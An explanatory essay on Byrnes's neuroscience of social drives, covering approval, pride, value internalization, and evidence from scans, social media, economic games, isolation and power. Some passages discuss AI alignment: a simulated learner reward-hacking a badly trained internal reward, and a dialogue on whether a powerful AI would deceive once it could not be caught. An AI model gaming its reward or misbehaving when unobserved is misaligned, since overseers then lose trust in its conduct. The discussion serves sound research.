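Suppose a woman's reward is her arousal multiplied by her warmth towards another person and by how pleased that person looks. Arousal runs from 0 to 1, and the other two run from −1 to 1. She feels equally warm towards her neighbour and her manager (0.5), and both look pleased (0.8). The neighbour raises her arousal only to 0.2, so his pleasure gives her a reward of 0.08. The manager can affect her career, so her arousal is 0.9 and the reward is 0.36. If she saw the manager as an enemy (−0.5), his pleasure would give her −0.36, and she would get a positive reward when he looked unhappy.

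The formula leaves some things out. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed. He also suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do, rather than a single quantity. He says little about what sets them, beyond suggesting that people who make good things happen tend to become friends.

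He has changed his mind about arousal. He used to think people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from people when interacting with them feels important. His nine-year-old son badly wanted to impress his parents, but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

Nothing in the formula refers to the woman herself. Byrnes argues that she still learns from the circuit to want to be liked, because it is most active when the other person is almost certainly thinking about her. Eye contact sets off the detectors strongly, and so does a person who turns to face her or walks up and says "hey".

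Suppose the circuit gives her a reward of 1 after 90% of the smiles people direct at her and 10% of the smiles she sees them direct at others. Temporal-difference learning would give a smile at her a value of about 0.9 and a smile at someone else a value of about 0.1. She would come to care much more about people being pleased with her than about people being pleased in general.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

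| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

These are names for four situations in which the same circuit produces reward, not for four separate drives. Byrnes acknowledges that the brain could just as well have had a separate circuit for each.

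Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the desire for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, even though he traces both to a single circuit. He explains this by differences in what sets the circuit off. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but does react to eye contact, would mostly learn to want approval. He suggests that many autistic people, by contrast, react readily to people at the edge of their vision but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it, and so learn compassion more than they learn to want approval.

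This could account for almost any mixture of the two traits. Byrnes draws one prediction from it, that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. He says the prediction isn't strong and that he hasn't checked it.

He becomes less confident as the argument goes on. He regards the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as settled, feels "pretty good" about the selective learning and the echo, and calls the circuit for compassion and approval speculative and at best oversimplified.

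### Approval that nobody has given

An hour after a meeting, a woman alone at her desk realises that a puzzling remark by her department head was a compliment, and she feels a rush of pleasure. Byrnes uses a similar example to argue that a thought can produce a real reward.

A learned value alone could not explain this for long. Consider a person who sees a large spider and then shuts her eyes. If only the sight of the spider produced a negative reward, she would learn that spiders are harmless as long as she doesn't look at them. She stays uneasy because, when she thinks of the spider, a short-term predictor triggers the innate reaction, which brings a negative reward. Byrnes thinks imagining an admiring face produces a positive reward in the same way. This reward is much weaker than that of a real compliment, but a person can have it at any time.

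Byrnes bases his account of pride on this. Late one evening, the woman rewrites a clumsy paragraph that nobody else will notice and briefly half-imagines how it would look to her manager, which gives her a small reward. Byrnes says he noticed himself doing something similar. When somebody important to him praised one of his posts, he felt an urge to reread it, and eventually decided he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

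He says he would not be surprised if a typical person glanced at an imagined audience 10,000 times a day. This is conjecture, since nobody has counted. He thinks the glances are so slight that people mostly don't notice them, which would make counting difficult.

Thinking of oneself as a person with a bad knee, unlike just feeling the pain, involves seeing oneself partly from outside. Byrnes thinks such self-images call up other people's opinions, so they tend to feel good when they show something others would admire. For example, a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will say that he wants to walk and is addicted to his book if his friends admire walkers, but that he wants to read and is too restless to sit still if they admire readers. Byrnes thinks his friends' admiration also affects which of the two he uses willpower to do, and which he would choose to want more.

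Some evolutionary psychologists attribute the same bias to an evolved instinct for self-deception, which Byrnes considers implausible as neuroscience. Another explanation is wishful thinking, in which people invent reasons to believe they have admirable traits. Byrnes once accepted this, but now thinks the bias comes earlier, from what feels good when people think about themselves at all. He concedes that opinions of others may be more closely tied to self-image in some people than in others.

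The desire for approval also leads people to follow norms. If a woman's friends admire honesty, being honest brings her their approval, real or imagined. The same process could make her value baggy jeans. People adopt only some of the norms around them because approval counts for more when it comes from someone who matters to them, so a thirteen-year-old might copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

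In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes compares two ways a man might become a proud wine expert. He might admire people who love wine and want to impress them. Or he might love the taste, start to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud because he resembles them. Byrnes says he is still unsure how the second way works. Including it makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because other people's approval no longer has to come first.

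### What brain scans and likes show

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) tested whether a good reputation and money affect the same parts of the brain. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, they scanned 19 people who read descriptions of themselves supposedly given by strangers, and who also gambled for money. A good reputation strongly activated the striatum, in areas that overlapped with those activated by money, according to a summary by their Japanese research institute, NIPS (2008). The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency" for rewards. Saxe and Haushofer (2008), in *For Love or Money*, highlighted a second paper in the same journal issue that suggested a similar overlap between money and status.

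Praise and money activate the same part of the striatum, which is good evidence that people find praise rewarding but weak evidence that they do so innately. People learn to value money, so they could equally have learned to value praise. *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* lists juice, money and approval among the things this circuitry responds to, so a response there doesn't show whether a reward is innate. A scan also averages over many neurons, so praise and money may activate different cells in the same area.

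Other scanning studies come closer to Byrnes's distinctions. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* reports that people used social media more if their nucleus accumbens responded more to gains in their own reputation than to gains in someone else's. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review, describes stronger activity in the striatum when people shared winnings with a close friend than with a stranger, and with a stranger than with a computer. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting would explain this pattern, but so would any theory in which people care more about their friends.

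The same review reports that a good reputation did not increase activity in the striatum of autistic participants, and attributes this to a general insensitivity to social rewards. Byrnes's explanation is narrower. He expects many autistic people to have a weak wish for admiration but fairly typical compassion. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to measure responses to admiration and compassion in the same people.

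Online behaviour provides much larger samples. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each post like a rat's lever press and each "like" as a reward. If posts have been earning many likes, each hour of waiting means missing more of them, so people should post sooner, although posting in quick succession takes more effort.

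In a simple version of this model, the effort of posting is C/τ, where τ is the time between posts, and the reward missed by waiting is R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward rate. Their sum is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄), so a 1 per cent rise in the reward rate should shorten the gap between posts by about half a per cent. On Instagram, Lindström and colleagues found that it shortened the gap by 0.34 per cent. When they compared high and low reward rates, the gap was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter at the high rate. On the three forums it was 8 to 18 per cent shorter.

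People might also post more when they have something good to show, and get more likes for the same reason. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. The experimenters set the number of likes, and people waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when they got 0 to 9 likes per post than when they got 10 to 19.

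So likes affect what people do, at least for a short time. These likes led to neither money nor followers, which makes it less likely that people were after either. But the participants had presumably seen likes on other sites and could have learned to value them there. A like is a mark on a screen, without a face or a voice, so Byrnes's circuit could respond to it only through learned associations. The researchers did not measure brain activity, and they note that people also post to express themselves and to build relationships.

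Frequent posting is a poor measure of how much someone wants approval. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best model combined learning from likes with habit, and the people who posted most often showed more signs of habit. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* reports that adolescents on Instagram adjusted faster to changes in likes than adults did, and felt worse in an experiment when their likes fell. Yet the adolescents posted less often, every 2.2 days compared with every 1.3 days for adults, although they got about twice as many likes per post.

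### Lonely mice and the missing circuit

The best evidence for an innate social drive in the hypothalamus comes from mice and concerns company rather than approval. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu and colleagues describe two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus. One group is active while a mouse is alone, and its activity is unpleasant and makes the mouse seek out others. Without these neurons, the mouse lacks the usual burst of social contact after isolation. The other group becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions. Its activity is pleasant and reduces the mouse's interest in further contact, much as a meal reduces hunger.

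Gentle touch activates the second group, which then inhibits the first. This circuit doesn't explain how the brain rewards approval, because touch has receptors in the skin, so genes can connect it to the hypothalamus without solving the symbol-grounding problem. A mouse can satisfy this need by huddling with others, whether or not they approve of it. People can also be lonely while widely admired, or content in the company of someone who has no particular opinion of them. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit.

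The finding still supports his proposal a little, because it shows that a few cells in the hypothalamus can produce a social motive and switch it off again. These cells are in the same area where he guesses the "thinking of a conspecific" flag might be, but that area contains many cell groups, so the shared location is weak evidence.

Rats provide some evidence of sympathy. They will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it, and in a maze they will choose a path that benefits another rat. Byrnes cites both findings but notes that neither requires a rat to share the other's feelings. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding to hear. If so, an innate detector for the sound would be enough to explain the behavior.

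One reader of *Social drives 1* suggested testing the theory on people, for instance by checking whether stage fright increases with the number of people looking at the speaker. Byrnes doubted this would settle much. If speakers who looked the audience in the eye were more frightened, he could say that eye contact caused the fear. If they were less frightened, he could say that frightened speakers look away. An experimenter could avoid this by controlling where the audience looks, but other theories also predict that an attentive audience is more frightening. Finding the proposed cells and showing that they respond to another person's pleasure would be a much better test.

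### Is prestige the real goal?

Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, among others, explain much of human behaviour as a pursuit of prestige. On this view, the woman wants her manager to be pleased with the report because he will then think more highly of her and her standing will rise. She may not feel that this is her motive because, they argue, people are better at winning prestige when they deceive themselves about wanting it.

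Byrnes thinks an employee finds her manager's pleasure rewarding when she sees it, and a rise in her standing is usually a by-product rather than the goal. This follows from his rule about means and immediate rewards, since she often isn't thinking about her future prestige.

In 2025 he considered this a minor dispute, since both theories predict roughly the same behaviour. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he gives it much more weight. Someone who wants only prestige has no reason to be honest when a lie is certain to stay hidden, while someone who takes pride in honesty does. He also points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character cannot raise anyone's standing.

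His other evidence is his own experience. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, even if the other person wouldn't mind the lie. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he is right, although he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his picture of himself as honest and correct, rather than to protect his prestige. That is a reasonable interpretation, though he could also be seeking prestige among people who admire frankness.

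The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Prestige could explain why evolution favoured a reward for approval, since well-liked people get more help and better allies, even if they don't seek approval for those benefits. Simler and Hanson's view is compatible with Byrnes's circuit as an account of why people have the motive, but is most open to challenge as an account of what they are trying to do at a given moment.

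### Can approval explain why people punish?

A reader of Byrnes's work on approval raised a different objection. The theory explains why the woman is honest among people who admire honesty, but not why she would punish a liar. Punishing him wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that she values honesty. If nobody had ever punished a liar, onlookers would not have learned to see punishment that way, so nobody would punish liars to win approval. Approval could therefore keep the practice going but not start it. Sympathy for the victims might start it when the offence does harm, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

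Byrnes replied with a two-step theory. For example, two sisters have to share a takeaway. One wants pizza and the other argues for sushi, which raises the chance that the first sister will have a worse evening. Her brain shifts how it classifies the other sister towards "enemy", and she gets angry and retaliates. No norm is involved yet. Such quarrels are common, so everyone learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

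After that, anger can serve as a signal. Suppose the woman admires a senior colleague who cares deeply about honesty. If she gets angry at a liar in front of this colleague, the colleague will infer that she cares about honesty too and will think well of her. The prospect of that approval makes the anger attractive. Byrnes adds that she may work herself up into feeling angry, or just act angry.

The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how a friend becomes an enemy. Byrnes admitted he had not worked that out in detail. His reply also accepts the main point of the objection, because in his theory the first punishments come from ordinary hostility towards someone who is in the way, not from approval.

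## Do socially taught values last when nobody is there to approve?

A boy tidies his room because it pleases his father. At nineteen he moves into his own flat, where nobody else sees his room. If his brain counts the missing praise as a reward of 0, tidying should slowly lose its value, because it still takes effort and no longer brings him anything. Some people do stop, but others go on tidying for the rest of their lives.

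Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, offer an explanation for why some people keep acting on a taught value when nobody is there to approve. While the father is around, the boy learns to predict what will please him. Once the father is gone, that prediction rewards the boy for tidying, as the praise used to. They call the learned predictor an *internal social reward* model and tested the idea on a simulated learner.

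### A learner that rewards itself

The learner moves around a five-by-five grid. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches a particular square, and each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes, or separate attempts, the caregiver leaves permanently.

The learner's total reward U is:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is a penalty for moving. R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal model's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the internal model's reward replaces the caregiver's only when the caregiver is absent.

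Suppose the square is four moves away, and getting there reduces the learner's reward by 0.18. With the caregiver present, the trip is worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, a learner with no internal model gets −0.18 for the same trip and 0 for staying put. A learner whose internal model has learned to predict 0.4 still gets 0.22.

In the simulations, the plain learner lost the behaviour after the caregiver left, while the learner with the internal model kept it. After learning on grids with one block, the learner with the model could also adapt to grids with five, without the caregiver there to reward it for finding new routes. A stored set of movements would have been little use on the new grids, but the learner could recognise when a new route worked because reaching the square still produced a reward. In another version, with more than one agent, the learner internalised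 behaviour that benefited others.

The square has become an end in itself, like a coin that is rewarding on its own. Imagined approval plays a similar role in Byrnes's account of pride, but in his model the Steering Subsystem can overrule a learned forecast, while nothing in the grid can overrule R_i.

That matters when the internal model is wrong. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained an internal model on a twelfth of the data. With that model, the learner's internal reward rose over time while the number of goals it reached fell.

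Machine-learning researchers call this *reward hacking*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model has seen too few examples and wrongly gives 0.05 for every moment the learner spends facing a certain wall. Twenty moments at the wall bring in 1.0, compared with 0.22 for reaching the square. The learner will find the wall sooner or later, and with the caregiver gone, no signal can correct the model's error. Similarly, a boy who had seen his father pleased with the room only a few times might come to feel satisfied whenever he had pushed everything under the bed.

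### What the grid leaves out

The simulated caregiver always detects whether the learner has reached the square. Parents and colleagues see much less, and can reward only what they see. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because other people's immediate reactions depend on how one comes across. An internal model trained on those reactions could predict them very accurately and still reward seeming honest over being honest.

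The learner also knows from P when the caregiver is absent. The woman who moved to a new team has a harder problem, because her new colleagues are present but say nothing about her careful reports, so P is 1 and R_s is 0. The formula then gives her no internal reward, and if her internal model keeps learning from social feedback, it will learn from their silence that careful reports don't please people. On this account, she would keep her standards better if she worked alone.

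Most absences are also temporary. The boy's father visits now and then, and the boy meets flatmates with standards of their own. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner mention that a caregiver might withdraw gradually, but they tested only a single, permanent departure, so we can't tell from their results whether a few visits a year would have repaired the badly trained model. That question is the most interesting one for anyone who thinks values need occasional real approval.

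No direct follow-up seems to have appeared, but two later models address related problems. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), artificial agents get an internal reward that depends on how their contribution compares with the average. The researchers built in this reward from the start, so the model can't show how anyone acquires it or whether it would last without the group.

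*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that gets plenty of social feedback, some of it from biased evaluators. Sycophantic evaluators, for example, reward whatever the learner already prefers. The learner also gets occasional checks against the truth, which it uses only to work out which evaluators to believe, not to learn the task itself. If people did something similar, a rare honest reaction could influence a learned value beyond its small direct effect, because it would change how much weight they gave to all the other reactions.

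### When a reward makes things worse

In the grid, the caregiver's reward could only help. With children it can backfire.

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group nothing. One to two weeks later, the experimenters put the pens out during free play and watched through a one-way mirror. The children who drew for a promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise.

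Temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this. If drawing has a value of 0.5 because it is fun, a certificate might raise the value to 1, and when the certificates stop, the value should fall back to 0.5 but no lower. Lepper and his colleagues thought that the children had inferred something about themselves. A child who draws to get a certificate can easily explain her drawing by the certificate, and may decide that she doesn't like drawing much.

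Many others repeated the experiment with variations. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies. They measured how long people kept at a task in their free time after the rewards had stopped, and gave the differences in standard deviations:

| What people got | Effect on free-time activity |
|---|---|
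| A reward for doing the task at all | −0.40 |
| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 means that roughly two-thirds of the unrewarded people kept at the task longer than the average rewarded person. Rewards had smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was, at −0.15 when given for doing it and −0.17 when given for finishing it. Tangible rewards tended to be more harmful for children than for college students, and praise tended to be less helpful.

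Deci and his colleagues explain the split with *cognitive evaluation theory*. People like to feel that they are acting by choice and are good at what they do. A promised prize makes them feel controlled, whereas they take praise mostly as a sign that they are doing well.

Critics thought the harm was much narrower. In *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation*, Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron (1999) argued that the effect of a reward depends on what people have to do to earn it, and that rewards make people feel more in charge of what they do. Deci and his colleagues replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* that this confuses control over getting the reward with the feeling that the activity is one's own choice. A girl who gets a sweet for every drawing has complete control over how many sweets she gets, but the drawing may no longer feel like her own idea.

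The critics responded with a larger analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Cameron, Banko and Pierce, 2001), which found harm only when the task was interesting and the reward was tangible, promised beforehand and loosely tied to how well people did. On dull tasks, rewards made people more likely to continue afterwards. Both camps therefore agree about the children with the certificates and find that praise helps. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing something well.

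The result for dull tasks may matter most for taught values. Few children tidy for fun, so paying them to do it may leave no prior enjoyment to spoil. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all the studies in these meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. Those tasks are very different from being honest or kind, so it is hard to be sure that the result applies to taught values.

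A 2008 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello came closer to answering this question. They found that 20-month-old toddlers who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less often than those who had received praise or nothing. Toddlers help readily without any reward, so the toy seems to have weakened a motive they already had, as in the drawing result. Praise seems to have done no harm, but it didn't visibly strengthen the motive either, since the praised toddlers did not clearly help more than those who got nothing.

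### Giving when nobody can know

Economists have a more direct way to remove approval from a moral choice. In the *dictator game*, one person gets some money, usually ten dollars, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who must accept the decision. Most people give something in ordinary versions of the game, but the experimenter can usually find out how much each person gave, so people may give to look decent.

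In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tested how much people would give a stranger when nobody could find out what they gave. Most people received an envelope containing ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. They went behind a screen, took out any ten pieces to keep, and sealed the rest inside for the stranger. A few envelopes held only blank paper from the start, so returning one without money didn't show that a person had kept any. About two-thirds of people left the stranger nothing, and fewer than one in ten left four dollars or more. In comparable games without this anonymity, only about a fifth gave nothing.

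This seems to count against pride, but later results were less clear. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick found no reliable drop in giving under similar anonymity in 1998. In 1996, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman kept Hoffman's secrecy but made the recipient the American Red Cross instead of an anonymous student. The average gift rose from about a tenth of the money to about three-tenths. So people give in secret when they think the recipient deserves it, and many of Hoffman's participants may have seen no good reason to give money to another student.

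Some giving depends on what the other person will think. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes told people who were about to divide ten dollars with another person that they could instead leave with nine, and the other person would never hear of the game. About a third took the offer, though they could have stayed and kept all ten dollars if they wanted only money, or shared it if they wanted to be generous. When the other person wasn't going to find out about the game either way, almost nobody paid to leave, so the people who left in the first version were apparently paying a dollar to avoid disappointing someone they would never meet.

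People may also be less generous elsewhere than they are in the laboratory. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer had someone give casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas while another stranger stood nearby. None of the people who didn't know they were in an experiment shared any chips with the second stranger.

Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other front desks in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent when it held some, even though the money made keeping it more tempting. Cohn and colleagues concluded that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. The staff were not completely unobserved, because another person had handed them the wallet, but that person left at once without giving a name or asking for a receipt.

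These studies suggest that many people care about being honest even when detection is unlikely, and that generosity to strangers depends much more than honesty does on who might know and whether giving seems called for. None of them tests how long either value lasts without approval. A student behind a screen goes without it for only an hour, then returns to friends and family who would be shocked if he stole.

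### Does decency need a chance of being caught?

Byrnes considers the longer term in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist who both represent his own thinking. He asks whether human-like social drives would keep a far more powerful artificial mind decent towards people, but much of the argument is about humans.

Whenever Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines that he has been caught. The pessimist argues that this image comes to mind only because getting caught is at least faintly possible, so nothing would hold back someone clever and powerful enough to find lies that nobody could conceivably discover. On this view, approval makes people cooperate only while they have roughly equal power and can shame one another.

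The optimist replies that Byrnes has misread his own motive, which is pride in being honest and correct, in private as well as in public. The optimist also thinks fear of getting caught would be a poor substitute for decency, since someone with only that fear would wait for a safe opportunity to misbehave.

The pessimist grants that pride works for a while but says that in the long run it needs "real-world anchors", meaning actual experiences of being praised or caught. He says people deteriorate when they have no social contact, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. And if people do need such experiences occasionally, the cause may be some setting in the brain that an engineer could change.

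The pessimist doubts that any setting would help. If a brain keeps correcting its gut reactions against an outside signal, it will eventually meet situations where the signal is wrong and learn the wrong thing. If it stops correcting them, the world and its own understanding will change until the old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both options unappealing but leans towards continued correction if he has to choose, partly because people already live that way.

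His verdict on the dialogue is that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they come about in the right way. He trusts pride that grows out of something the person already enjoys or dislikes more than pride copied from admired people. His own honesty, he thinks, grew out of an innate dislike of being confused. He doesn't say why such a motive would last, but it's plausible because confusion feels just as bad to someone alone on an island, so part of the motive would still have a ground-truth signal. This dislike would protect clear thinking better than honesty towards others, though, because people can lie without being confused.

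The grid simulation partly supports both sides. A frozen internal reward was enough when the caregiver had taught it well, even on grids the caregiver had never seen, but a badly taught learner drifted further and further from what the caregiver wanted. So whether a learner needs later contact may depend on how accurate its internal reward was to begin with, which the learner cannot check by itself.

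### What isolation does to people

Evidence from solitary confinement supports the pessimist's claim that people deteriorate without company. Prisoners in long isolation report high rates of anxiety, and some report hallucinations. In New York City's jails, Fatos Kaba and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of admissions included time in solitary, but those admissions accounted for about half of all acts of self-harm. Jails don't choose people for solitary at random, however, so those sent there may already have been more likely to harm themselves. A year-long study in Colorado found no general decline among isolated prisoners, though other researchers have strongly disputed that result.

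Even the worst of these findings concern mental health rather than values. A prisoner who can't sleep and hears voices may value honesty as much as he ever did, but he has little chance to show it. The few people he meets are guards, who may treat him as an enemy.

The desire for company doesn't seem to fade quickly either. In a 2020 study, Livia Tomova and colleagues kept 40 volunteers alone for ten hours. Afterwards the volunteers craved company, and their midbrains responded to pictures of people socialising much as they responded to pictures of food after ten hours without eating. This resembles growing hunger more than extinction, although such a short study is weak evidence about what happens over years.

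The only evidence over decades comes from unusual cases. Christopher Knight walked into the Maine woods in 1986, aged 20, and lived there for 27 years, hardly speaking to anyone. He survived by burgling nearby cabins about a thousand times. After his arrest, he told the journalist Michael Finkel that he knew stealing was wrong and had felt guilty every time. If he was telling the truth, a value he had learned as a child lasted for decades with almost no social approval, though it didn't stop him from stealing. But he was awaiting sentencing, which gave him a reason to express remorse, and the real chance of being caught may have helped sustain his sense that stealing was wrong.

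### What power does

Power is easier to study, because experimenters can assign it. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off, and they did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second experiment, people who had scored higher on honesty took less at first, but their honesty didn't keep them from taking more as time went on.

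This experiment supports the pessimist's claim on a small scale, with two reservations. First, leaders with more power could also take more money, so they may have given in to a bigger temptation without caring any less about fairness. Second, as the optimist would expect, a study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people less selfish if being moral mattered a lot to how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it mattered little.

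Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had immunity. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel used this as a test outside the laboratory, comparing unpaid tickets by country. Diplomats from countries with a lot of corruption had far more of them, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. None of the diplomats faced punishment, so the difference probably came from what they had learned at home. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98 per cent.

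Unlike most of the others, the Scandinavians behaved as though pride were enough. But they still had other people's approval to consider, since they worked every day with compatriots who would have thought less of them for a pile of unpaid tickets, and the city kept a list. Lee Kuan Yew's case has the same weakness, because he had to win elections and had colleagues whose opinion he valued. His government also detained political opponents without trial, so not everyone would accept him as an example of decency in power.

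The pessimist worries about someone who has complete power and nobody whose reaction could count as a correction. Almost none of the evidence covers that case, because people who escape punishment usually still want someone's good opinion, and people who lose all company usually have no power over anyone. The nearest human cases are dictators surrounded by flatterers. Their records are mostly bad, but ruthless people are more likely to become dictators in the first place, so those records don't show how much of the harm comes from losing honest feedback.

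## Are all human values traceable to innate drives?

Byrnes holds that every human desire, including the desire for justice and concern for strangers, comes directly or indirectly from innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he places innate social reactions "upstream" of compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness, and calls this part of his theory "rock-solid in my mind". How long a value lasts without reward doesn't settle where it came from. Christopher Knight seems to have kept believing that stealing was wrong through 27 years in the woods, but he may have acquired that belief as a boy because he wanted his parents' approval.

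Friedrich Nietzsche held a similar view in the nineteenth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche*, he traced human psychology to animal drives such as sexuality and aggression, either directly or through the forms those drives have taken over history.

The claim that all human values trace indirectly to innate drives is almost impossible to deny if "indirectly" is read loosely. A newborn who found nothing good or bad would have no reason to learn to want anything, so every later desire depends partly on innate drives, but only in the weak sense that it also depends on oxygen. The claim is more interesting if it means that each desire got its value through a chain of rewards ending in particular innate reactions, and that someone born without those reactions would never have the desire.

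It is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that all human values are traceable to innate drives. In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes points out that no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. But even such a movement wouldn't refute him, because if admired people cared about leaves, others could learn to care through Approval Reward.

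A better counterexample would be someone who has never felt sympathy, wanted approval or minded unfairness, but who reads about justice and comes to care about it for its own sake. Researchers would need an independent way to check that these reactions were missing, such as recording from the cells that produce them. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could always say that the person must have a hidden reaction because they care about justice. Nobody has yet found those cells in people, so the claim is harder to refute than a good scientific claim should be.

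### Values learned from language

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a larger role. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that human values are mainly concepts people learn from language and are only "loosely coupled" to innate drives. He credits Byrnes with inspiring many of his ideas, and expects his account to be wrong in many details.

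On this account, a child hears adults call people honest, cruel or fair, and her cortex learns to predict what they will say. Because people talk about right and wrong so much, she can form clear concepts of honesty and cruelty before she cares about either. Her brain also learns which concepts go with reward. Her parents praise her for being honest, and words like "good" already have a positive value for her. That value then spreads to other concepts her cortex represents similarly.

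Suppose, with made-up numbers, that her cortex represents each concept as a pair of numbers, and her brain has learned to value only the first. Freedom is (1, 0), so its value is 1. The abolition of slavery starts at (0.2, 0.9), so its value is 0.2. She then spends years listening to preachers who mention abolition and freedom together, and abolition moves to (0.8, 0.5). Its value is now 0.8, although nobody has ever rewarded her for opposing slavery. Millidge thinks propaganda works this way too, and that the same process helps explain why people's opinions on unrelated political issues tend to go together.

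He describes two ways such values can guide her actions. She can ask herself what she should do and, without relying on reward, let her cortex fill in the answer much as it would complete a sentence. Her cortex can also signal the areas that produce dopamine, so that the concept itself becomes rewarding.

Millidge thinks both matter most when people have enough food and shelter, because innate rewards then give them little guidance. He expects people to abandon cultural roles that threaten those needs. This is probably true of many roles, but there are exceptions. During the siege of Leningrad, several scientists at a plant institute starved to death while guarding a collection of edible seeds.

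### A general drive for control

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, accepts that people have innate drives but thinks a few general ones explain most of what people do. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he derives the desires for power, knowledge, status and fun from *empowerment*, a drive for control over the future. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, love and altruism.

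Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment as a mathematical measure in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the information capacity of an agent's "actuation channel", which roughly means how much difference the agent's actions can make to what it later senses. Cannell prefers a version that measures the difference they can make to the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

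A is the agent's actions, S is the later state of the world, and I is how much information the actions give about that state. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A woman who can bring about any of eight situations by next week has three bits of empowerment. If she is in a prison cell and can bring about only two, she has one bit.

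On this view, people don't need a separate drive for status. An employee whose manager respects her and will grant any of several requests can bring about more outcomes than a colleague he ignores. Cannell thinks children learn to influence other people's minds much as they learn to control their own limbs.

Byrnes thinks the desire for status has its own innate circuitry. In an online exchange with Cannell, he pointed out that people feel envy and anger towards fictional characters, whom they can't control, and that genes partly explain why some people care about status more than others. Cannell replied that genes could cause those differences by adjusting general settings, such as how curious someone is. Byrnes admitted that he knew of no part of the hypothalamus or brainstem where stimulation makes people feel high in status.

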